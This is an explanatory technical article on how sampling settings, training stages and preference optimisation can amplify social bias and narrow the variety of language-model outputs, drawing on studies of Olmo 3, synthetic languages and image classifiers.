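# Bias amplification and output homogenisation through feedback between language models and users

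## What bias amplification and homogenisation mean, and how models and users influence each other

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, most of it by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Bias amplification means that a model's output shows a social skew more strongly than a stated baseline, such as its training text or the judgements of ordinary people. Homogenisation means that a set of outputs becomes less varied, whether the outputs come from one model, several models or the people who use them. Both could grow over time if model output changes what people write and later models train on that writing, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop.

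### From probabilities to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws.

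Suppose the text so far is "The engineer picked up", and the model gives "his" a probability of 0.7, "her" 0.2 and "their" 0.1. If the software samples from these probabilities without adjusting them, it will choose "his" about 70 times in 100.

Operators often adjust the probabilities before the draw. One way is to set a temperature, τ. The software divides every score *z* by τ, which makes a token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/τ) (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*). This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the three probabilities, and after rescaling "his" has 0.91, "her" 0.07 and "their" 0.02. Another way is top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p* and discards the rest. With *p* at 0.9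 and the original probabilities, it keeps "his" and "her" and discards "their".

So a skew can grow and variety shrink without any change in what the model has learned. In practice the effect may be small. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, generated more than three million texts about 220 occupations, using temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 and two other settings. The sampling setting and the type of prompt (the text a user submits) had a statistically detectable effect on the share of women but explained less than 3% of its variation.

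### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in passages of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which only continues text. The base model retains an imperfect summary of its training data, which some writers compare to lossy compression, a way of storing data that discards some of the information.

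Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI has published its model OLMo 3 with the training data and a copy of the model from the end of each stage, so outsiders can follow the sequence. Gadhia and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as continued training on examples of instructions with good responses, about 2.1 million pairs for OLMo 3. Direct preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers in which one ranks above the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

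Preference optimisation trains a model towards answers that human or machine judges prefer. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the outputs. Even a mild preference among judges can have a large effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If two answers start at 50% each, with rewards of 1.1 and 1.0, and β is 0.1, the answer with the higher reward ends at 73%. Judges may also have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar-sounding text when quality is equal. If so, even ideal training would shift the model towards conventional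 answers, and collecting more ratings of the same sort would not correct this.

### Amplified compared with what?

A model reproduces a bias when its output has the same skew as its training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) defines amplification as making certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training data's statistics would suggest. The term comes from research on image recognition. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that it appealed to researchers there partly because it requires no prior view of what a fair result would be. A model that applies a label to men and women at very different rates does not amplify bias if the rates in the training data are the same.

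Bias amplification is measured by comparing a share in a model's output with a baseline, and the result depends on the baseline, so any claim of amplification needs to state which one it uses. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers and 15 of the engineers are women. If women make up 25% of the engineers in its training text, the model has amplified the skew towards men by ten percentage points. If 15% of working engineers are women, the same stories also match the labour market. If the public guesses 10%, the stories are also less skewed than popular belief.

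Published studies differ on whether models exaggerate existing gender skews. *FinGPT* (2023), which introduced a family of Finnish models, compared the gender of the names that a model gave to holders of various occupations with Finnish labour statistics, and found a broad match. This indicates a skew without evident exaggeration, but does not show whether the training text had the same shares. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used American employment figures and people's ratings of how male or female a job seems as baselines, and found that four models were more skewed than both. Thaler and colleagues, who also had access to the training text, found that women were scarcer in it than in the American workforce, and scarcer still in the base model's output. A later version of the same model, after preference training, over-represented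 women in most occupations.

Averages can also hide amplification. Thaler and colleagues subtract the share of women in the training text from the share in the output for each occupation, then take the mean. If a model raises the share of women among nurses from 80% to 90% and lowers it among engineers from 20% to 10%, the mean change is zero, even though both stereotypes have become stronger. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, similarly criticised the original image-recognition measure for mixing different types of amplification and ignoring that some groups are more common in the data to begin with.

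### Three kinds of homogenisation

Variety is a property of a set. *The convergence paradox* warns against sliding from statements about a collection of texts to statements about any one mind, since people can feel distinctive inside a group that is growing more uniform. Even for sets, the word covers three different situations:

- one model repeats itself when many people put the same question to it;
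- different models give the same answers as each other;
- the people who use models become more alike in what they write or think.

Repetition within a model, similarity between models, and users becoming more alike are separate effects, and none implies another. If one model always suggests "river" as a metaphor for time and another always suggests "thief", each repeats itself completely, but they never agree. If both suggest "river" half the time and "thief" half the time, each has some variety, but their suggestions are indistinguishable. In either case, users who ignore the suggestions stay as different as they were.

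Sameness is not always a fault. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort tasks by the kind of variety a user would want. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time. A mathematics problem should get one result, though the method may vary, and repeated requests for a riddle should get different riddles. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, extends the point to safety, where developers want models to refuse consistently to give dangerous advice.

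Collision probability and the effective number of choices are the measures of variety that matter most for the evidence. Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. For the engineer's pronouns this is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and at temperature 0.5 it rises to 0.83. The effective number of equally likely choices is one divided by the collision probability, and here it falls from 1.9 to 1.2.

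Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it should resemble. If human writers used the three pronouns at the original rates, the model at temperature 0.5 would have a ratio of about 1.5. A ratio above one is called mode collapse, which means the model gives its most likely answers far more often than the target population would, and a ratio below one is called over-dispersion, or too much variety. Both occurred on programming problems, where the researchers scored structural similarity instead of exact matches and four models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64.

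Many studies use embedding similarity because exact matches are rare in long texts. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. Real vectors have hundreds of entries. In a simplified example with two entries, answers at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have pairwise scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.79. Some studies report the average distance, which is one minus the average similarity, or 0.21 in this example.

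Such a score also needs a comparison point. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82 across 42 models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) points out that answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, while answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt score about 0.7. A score of 0.82 therefore looks like near-total agreement when compared with 0.11, but is only moderately higher than 0.7.

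### The loop in four links

The supposed cycle between models and users has four links:

1. **Human text to model.** Training converts a collection of writing into probabilities.
2. **Model to output.** Post-training and sampling settle which of the learned possibilities users actually see.
3. **Output to user.** People read, accept, edit or reject what the model produces, and their own wording or opinions may change.
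4. **User to model.** The texts people write, or the ratings they give, enter the training of a later model.

Evidence for one link in the cycle does not establish the whole cycle, because an effect can fade between links. Users may discard the blandest suggestions, and developers may filter what they train on. An audit of a chatbot's answers provides evidence about the link from model to output. An experiment in which people write with an assistant provides evidence about the link from output to user, but leaves open whether their essays ever reach a training set in quantities that matter. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites separate bodies of work on narrow outputs, on training with synthetic text and on homogenised users, and takes them together to suggest an emerging feedback loop, which is about as strong a claim as that material supports.

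Retraining a language model on its users' writing need not further reduce the differences between them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which each writer has a preferred style *r* and settles on the mixture (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*, where *q* is the style of the shared language model and λ is the pressure to conform to it. Retraining the language model on what the writers produce changes *q*. But if λ is the same for everyone, *q* cancels when one writer's equation is subtracted from another's, so the difference between their styles is (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferences, whatever the value of *q*.

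Suppose two writers would naturally put semicolons in 10% and 50% of their sentences, and λ is 0.5. If they use a language model fixed at 60%, they settle at 35% and 55%. If the model retrains on their text, it settles at 30% and they settle at 20% and 40%. In both cases, conformity halves the gap between the writers from 40 points to 20. Retraining changes only the rate they move towards. This result assumes that the model accurately learns its users' average. A model that lost rare features at each retraining would behave differently. Thejaswi and colleagues also test their equations only on simulated writers.

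### The main worry, and the case for some convergence

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) join the four links into one argument in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Training text over-represents dominant languages and ideologies. Training then favours frequent patterns and smooths over minority ones. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, absorb those patterns, and produce the text from which later models learn. They argue that this causes a drift towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated groups rather than towards a neutral middle. They expect it to affect perspectives and ways of reasoning as well as style, and fear that models will "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". People who never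 use a chatbot may also be affected, since, as Sourati says in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, people feel pressure to match those around them who write in a certain way.

The step about training is the most open to challenge. A model that learned its training text perfectly would produce rare phrases exactly as often as people do. Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this. They show that the gap between the collision probabilities of model and population cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1. Predicting the next token does not in itself push towards the common answer, so narrowing has to come from imperfect learning, post-training or sampling. Commercial chatbots involve all three, so the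 concern remains, but it is about particular stages and settings.

The other reply is that some convergence is useful. Thejaswi and colleagues note that shared conventions make writing clearer and easier to evaluate, and that assistance removes errors. Sourati and colleagues accept much of this. They add that too much diversity makes coordination harder, that a standard language can reduce prejudice against speakers of nonstandard dialects, and that text with fewer personal markers reveals less about its author. The disagreement is then about how much convergence is desirable, and there is a reason to expect too much when each writer chooses alone. In the analysis by Thejaswi and colleagues, a writer who adopts the common style gains all the benefit of being easy to read, while the loss of a distinctive voice falls partly on everyone else. The size of that loss among real users is unknown.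 Sourati and colleagues list the long-term cognitive effects of relying on these models as an open question, citing a lack of studies that follow the same people over time.

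## Small models trained on a known language: what imperfect learning does to variety and bias

Sourati and colleagues' argument about homogenisation assumes that training smooths over rare and minority patterns. Researchers can test this by training small models on an artificial language, where they know the true probability of every sentence and can compare it with the probability the model has learned. They cannot do this with English, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence.

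### What a model keeps from its training text

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Is Forgetting* that training is a form of lossy compression. They compare it to an MP3 file, which leaves out frequencies that people generally cannot hear. A language model, they say, keeps the information in a text that helps predict what comes next and discards much of the rest.

To measure this, they examine a model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers into which it converts each token as it processes a passage. Complexity, I(*X*;*Z*), is the amount of information that these representations (*Z*) carry about the preceding text (*X*). Expressivity, I(*Y*;*Z*), is the amount they carry about the following text (*Y*). An ideal compression keeps only what helps with prediction, so the researchers divide expressivity by complexity and treat a ratio of one as the best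 possible.

Neither quantity is easy to compute for a large model. Conklin and colleagues scale every representation to the same length, which places them all on a sphere, and scatter random reference points over that sphere. They then assign each representation mostly to the points nearest to it. If the assignments spread evenly over the points, the representations are varied. If the assignments spread much less among cases with the same preceding word, the representations carry a lot of information about that word.

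They applied this to copies of OLMo 2, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, saved at different points in its pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter version first gained information about the following text, then, for most of its training, lost information about the preceding text and moved towards the ideal ratio. A 1-billion-parameter version went through only the first phase. Across 47 openly available models, those nearer the ideal ratio also tended to score higher on standard tests (a correlation of 0.52).

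These measurements of representations do not show whether a model's answers are less varied or more stereotyped than human ones. There is some reason to expect models to handle rare content worse, because both quantities are averages over a body of text, and a distinction that matters only in unusual passages contributes little to either. But losing a distinction can also make answers more varied. Suppose people in one town always follow "a cup of" with "tea" and people in another always follow it with "coffee". A model that has lost the distinction between the towns will use each word half the time, so its answers will be more varied than those of either town.

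*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) examined where the lost probability goes. The researchers trained a model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, because they could compute the exact probability of any sentence in it. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on another 500,000.

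The new models gave the fresh sentences too little probability. Any imperfect model must do this on average, because its mean error in log probability over such sentences is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, and the missing probability went to ill-formed sentences rather than common ones. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

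### Why errors can narrow or widen the output

Skobelev and colleagues offer a general account of which way the errors go. In symbols, their collision ratio is *R* = C(*q*)/C(*p*), where C is collision probability, *q* the model's distribution and *p* the true one. They ask what *R* would be on average if someone trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. The answer is

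E[*R*] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(*p*).

Variance measures how much the trained models differ from one another. Bias here has its statistical meaning, the average model's probability for each answer minus the true probability. The second term is the sum of the squares of these differences. The alignment term is twice the sum of the differences, each multiplied by the true probability of its answer. It is positive when the average model gives too much probability to answers that are already common, and negative when it gives them too little. The other two terms are never negative.

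Suppose that the true shares of two answers are 0.7 and 0.3, and that training is equally likely to produce a model with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 or one with 0.8 and 0.2. The models are right on average, but their collision probabilities (the chance that two answers from the same model match) are 0.52 and 0.68, which average 0.60, while the true value is 0.58. The average is too high because an error towards the common answer adds 0.10 to the collision probability, while an equal error the other way subtracts only 0.06. All of the excess in this case comes from variance between training runs. It arises only when people share a model, because two answers from separately trained models would still match 58% of the time.

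If every trained model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is zero, the squared bias is 0.02 and the alignment term is −0.08. The collision probability therefore falls to 0.52, and the answers are too varied. If every model gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the alignment term is +0.08 and the collision probability rises to 0.68.

*R* measures only variety. A model that gave two answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, when the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, would have a ratio of exactly one. So a good ratio does not rule out a serious social skew.

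### Experiments with more and less data

To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages in which the next token depends on the previous 16. For each language, they trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. The models for the first language started from random parameters, while those for the second started with a strong preference for 32 of that language's most common tokens.

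Before any training on the first language, the models were far too varied, with a ratio of about 0.24. They were still too varied after training on the smallest samples, but at most sample sizes they repeated themselves too much. On the second language, the ratio was about 5.2 before training and still about 4.5 after 500 training sequences. Variance and squared bias accounted for most of the excess repetition. The alignment term, which reflects the preference for common tokens, was positive after training only for samples of roughly 2,300 to 21,500 sequences, where it accounted for at most 31% of the excess.

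The researchers conclude that this kind of training has no built-in tendency towards too much or too little variety, and their formula supports this. Still, on the first language, too little variety was more common than too much once the samples were not very small. Limited data can therefore produce some mode collapse even without the effects of judges or sampling settings. In both languages the gap shrank as the samples grew.

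Two further experiments used human data and four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The first used questions from three large opinion surveys. The researchers gave each model a persona, with details such as decade, age, sex, race, region and education, and a question with lettered options. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. The human baseline was the share of respondent pairs within a demographic group who gave the same answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on individual respondents' answers, with training sets ranging from about ten answers to 4.7 million. The second experiment did the same with accepted solutions to programming problems, and compared the structure of the programs.

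| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, all data | Code, before | Code, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.035 | 0.971 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.637 | 0.974 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.740 | 0.915 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.844 | 1.003 |

The figures are median collision ratios, and the survey columns give the range over the three surveys. Three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys, so they offered about one third to two thirds as many effective choices as people did. With all the human data, every median came close to one.

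Fine-tuning on a little data could make a model's variety less accurate. The smaller Qwen model started with a variety ratio of 0.99 on the US General Social Survey, where 1 is the right amount of variety. Early fine-tuning raised the ratio to 2.22 before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every median ratio on every survey stayed within 10% of 1.

All four models had already been through post-training, so their starting ratios cannot show what pretraining does by itself. The survey baseline included people whose answers were in the training data. Against respondents excluded from both training and validation, the final medians were 1.03 to 1.08, which is slightly too narrow. The evidence of excess variety in code is weaker than the ratios suggest, because the comparison includes only valid Python, which the two Qwen models produced in only 43% and 14% of their attempts before fine-tuning.

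Even so, the results suggest that low variety is not a fixed property of language models. Given enough examples from a population, these models matched its variety closely. Developers of commercial chatbots do not usually train them to match a population's variety, and they would first have to decide which population to use.

### How far a guarantee reaches

More data helps because of the Kullback–Leibler limit that Skobelev and colleagues prove, which in symbols is:

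|C(*p*) − C(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p*‖*q*).

The divergence on the right is the model's average prediction loss on text from the true distribution, minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve. If training brings the loss close to that minimum, the model's variety must be close to the population's. Their proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that also limits social skews, because it implies that the model's probability for any kind of answer can be wrong by at most √(KL/2). If 30% of the engineers in the true distribution are women and the divergence is 0.01, then between about 23% and 37% of the engineers in the model's output must be women.

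For long answers the guarantee soon stops limiting the gap, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 1, and the formula then allows any gap. The guarantee is also weak where the true distribution is very varied. In the first artificial language, a typical context has about 177 effective choices for the next token, which is a collision probability of about 0.006, so a permitted gap of 0.1 is many times larger than the probability itself. Actual errors can be much smaller than the limit. When the researchers checked a sharper version of the limit on 150,000 contexts, the typical error was 14% of the maximum.

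This reassurance does not apply to preference optimisation, which does not aim to match the distribution of human text. It also does not apply if the software changes the learned probabilities before drawing an answer, even when those probabilities are close to the human distribution.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

If a model has learned a 70/30 split between "he" and "she" perfectly, its output at a temperature of 0.5 splits about 84/16. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the split is 100/0. The collision ratio rises from 1 to 1.27 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 1.72 under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature enlarges an existing skew but leaves a 50/50 split unchanged.

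Choosing the most likely answer maximises accuracy. If one of two answers is right in 70% of cases and nothing in the input tells the cases apart, always giving that answer is right 70% of the time. Guessing at random in the same 70:30 proportion is right only 58% of the time. Classifiers, programs that assign a label to each input, usually choose the most likely label for this reason. Researchers first studied bias amplification in classifiers.

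### Earlier findings from classifiers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 16% in the model's labels for new ones. For each activity, the researchers took the gender that was more common in training and measured how much its share rose in the predictions. The average rise was 5 percentage points overall and 7.2 points for activities where one gender already made up at least 70% of the people in training. On a second dataset, which pairs people with everyday objects, the average rise was 3.6 points.

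Much of this seems to come from the step that turns scores into labels. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the predictions for the second dataset and found that the model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off score until the two shares matched, amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They have other objections to that measure, but this result shows how sensitive it is to a cut-off chosen after training.

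In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) distinguish between amplification that a classifier can't avoid without losing accuracy and amplification that better training would remove. The first kind occurs when the input is weaker evidence of the right label than the overall class frequencies are. In a mathematical example, three quarters of cases belong to one class, and the averages of the two classes are half a standard deviation apart. The most accurate possible classifier then assigns the majority label to about 99% of cases.

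The avoidable kind arises when there is too little training data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then gives too much weight to weakly informative features. If more of these features are associated with one class than with the other, the classifier predicts that class too often, even when both are equally common in the data. The effect shrank as Leino and colleagues added data. On a set of celebrity photographs with the label "attractive", their method of removing such features eliminated 95% of the excess.

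*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* tested more conditions, using two artificial groups made by inverting the colours of some images and controlling how often each group went with each label. Amplification appeared when the data were partly biased, but not when they were unbiased or when group and label always went together. It was strongest early in training. Models with too little or too much capacity amplified the bias more. Beyond a certain point, more data reduced amplification, but very small training sets also produced little of it, probably because the models had not yet learned the bias.

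When the model could recognise the group more easily than the correct label, it relied on the group and amplified the bias, but it often dampened the bias when the label was easier to recognise. A later paper, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), describes mathematically how factors such as the number of parameters, group imbalance and label errors combine.

It is not clear how much of this applies to chatbots. The controlled experiments used images with two possible labels, whereas a language model that samples its answers need not give the majority answer every time. The language experiments did find similar effects from scarce data and from always choosing the most likely answer. We would need a separate test to find out whether, for example, a language model relies on gender because it is easier to recognise than competence.

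### Shrinking a finished model

Engineers also use "compression" to mean making a finished model smaller so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation stores the parameters with less precision, and pruning removes some of them. This process is different from the loss of information during training, and results about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

Compressing a language model can make it lose a larger proportion of what it knew about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and found this pattern on PopQA, a set of questions about both kinds of subject. The compressed models were still most accurate on well-known subjects. With one mild form of pruning, 19% of previously correct answers about obscure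 subjects became wrong, compared with 38–40% for the other subjects. Even under mild settings, where the usual overall scores hardly change, 22–35% of previously correct answers on PopQA became wrong. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions, so it may depend on the test.

Social bias moved in both directions. Under one form of quantisation, Wu and colleagues found that stereotyped choices rose by about 6 percentage points on items about men and fell by about 4 on items about women, while the overall figure barely changed. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found similar cancellation in 50 quantised versions of ten models. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without significantly changing the overall score. Where overall scores did change, they were about as likely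 to improve as to get worse. Answers with the highest uncertainty in the original model were the most likely to switch, as one would expect if quantisation adds small errors that can change close decisions in either direction.

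## Olmo 3: where a chatbot's range of answers narrows during training

Skobelev and colleagues could not tell at which stage of training the range of their chat models' answers had narrowed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) addresses this question by comparing 13 published 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 from different points in its training.

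### Three routes from one base model

All 13 models descend from the same base model, which learned from about 6 trillion tokens of text. Its developers took it in three directions:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimisation on about 200,000 pairs of answers followed, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.
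- **Instruct** answers directly. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then had about 260,000 preference pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** skips fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Its six versions apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

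Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks. Three involve summarising, three programming, four reasoning, two following instructions and one writing stories. The other two, PRISM and WildBench, include questions on which people's values differ. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning, so that only the final answers counted.

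They measured variety in four ways. The main one is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to estimate the number of distinct answers among the 16, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 would count as about 1.4. A lexical measure counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and adjusts for length. The last uses a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another.

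### Losses at each stage

The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for fine-tuning is a net result, because Instruct started from a model that had already lost 62% and its broader examples restored some of that. Preference optimisation then removed much of what remained. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, it cut the average distance between Instruct's summaries from 0.282 to 0.083. Think's average was already down to 0.090 before this stage, and it fell to 0.064.

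The direction of change varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, preference optimisation raised Instruct's distance from 0.105 to 0.141. Reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's variety on that task.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but it also improved much less than Instruct and Think, so it may have stayed varied because training changed it little. Its versions solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

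Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout to keep the comparison even, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The base model's answers would probably have been more varied at 1.0, which would make the losses of variety larger.

They also made Think skip its reasoning, to test whether reasoning before answering was what kept its answers similar. They conclude that this did not restore variety on any task, and their figures support that for most tasks but not for summarising. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the distance between the final Think model's summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on both sets of news articles. However, the quality of the summaries also dropped sharply, so the added variety may have come mostly from bad summaries.

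### Narrower meaning in varied words

Averaged over all tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 distinct answers to 1.8, but the lexical measure held steady or rose on most tasks. For stories, Think's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the assistants express much the same content in varied words.

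This is a fair reading of most of the results, but on XSum and GSM8K the lexical score fell too. Part of its rise elsewhere may only mean that the assistants repeat themselves less within a single answer than a base model does, since the measure also penalises that kind of repetition.

On PRISM's questions about values, the choice of measure affects how much diversity Think appears to have lost. Its embedding distance fell by 78%, but its answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed (1.04 on a scale where 1 is neutral). Instruct's answers agreed slightly more often than they contradicted each other (0.95). Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions were real differences of opinion or incoherence. They also did not measure which viewpoints had disappeared.

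### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

If a base model gives eight right answers and eight different wrong ones, training that removes the wrong ones will reduce variety without losing anything useful. Lake et al. (2025) defend a broad version of this view. They found that a base model given examples and rough hints about content could produce responses as similar to an assistant's as different assistants' responses are to each other. They take this to mean that current post-training keeps the useful part of what the base model already does and adds nothing to it.

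Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers, then between only the correct ones, and calculated how much of the overall fall in distance also appeared among the correct answers. If the average distance fell from 0.30 to 0.10 for all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 for correct ones, half of the fall would be a real narrowing of correct answers.

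The share was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, and 57–64% in mathematics. On the two programming tasks, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval, but the HumanEval figure depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs, they judged Think's to be much more alike than the base model's, although the numbers they quote for the two models come from different sets of problems.

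Narrowing among right answers limits the benefit of asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, this method added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Think had little room to improve, but its repeated attempts also added almost no new information. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the method made every model less accurate because the models' answers tended to agree on the misconception.

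Repeated attempts also help when a user needs only one of them to succeed. Think solved more of the HumanEval problems than Instruct at the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct solved more with 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern, in which reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improves single attempts but often makes a set of attempts less likely to contain a success.

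No such split exists for stories or contested questions, where losing variety matters most. The assistants' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged those comparisons. If it rates conventional stories higher, some of the apparent gain in quality reflects the loss of variety.

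### Why preference optimisation concentrates answers

The mathematics of preference optimisation explains how a judge's preferences turn into a loss of variety. Let π_ref be the model's probabilities before this stage, π its probabilities afterwards, and *r*(*y*) the reward for answer *y*. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. To find the best π, define

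π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the ideal result. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same target. As Song (2026) explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, it raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other, without building a separate model of the reward.

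GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β). If β is 0.001, a reward that is higher by 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two answers have equal rewards, their odds don't change, so answers that start at 60% and 40% should end there.

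They will not stay there if judges also like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting remedy it proposes, write the reward as

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log π_ref(*y*).

Here *r*_true is the real quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the judges' typicality bias. The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the formula for π\* gives

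π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β).

The starting probabilities are now raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. The two equally good answers then have weights of 0.6⁵ = 0.078 and 0.4⁵ = 0.010, so the split becomes about 88/12. Sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect on these two answers.

### How strong is the taste for the familiar?

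Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer that was more predictable to a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. As the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above, an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17–19 percentage points.

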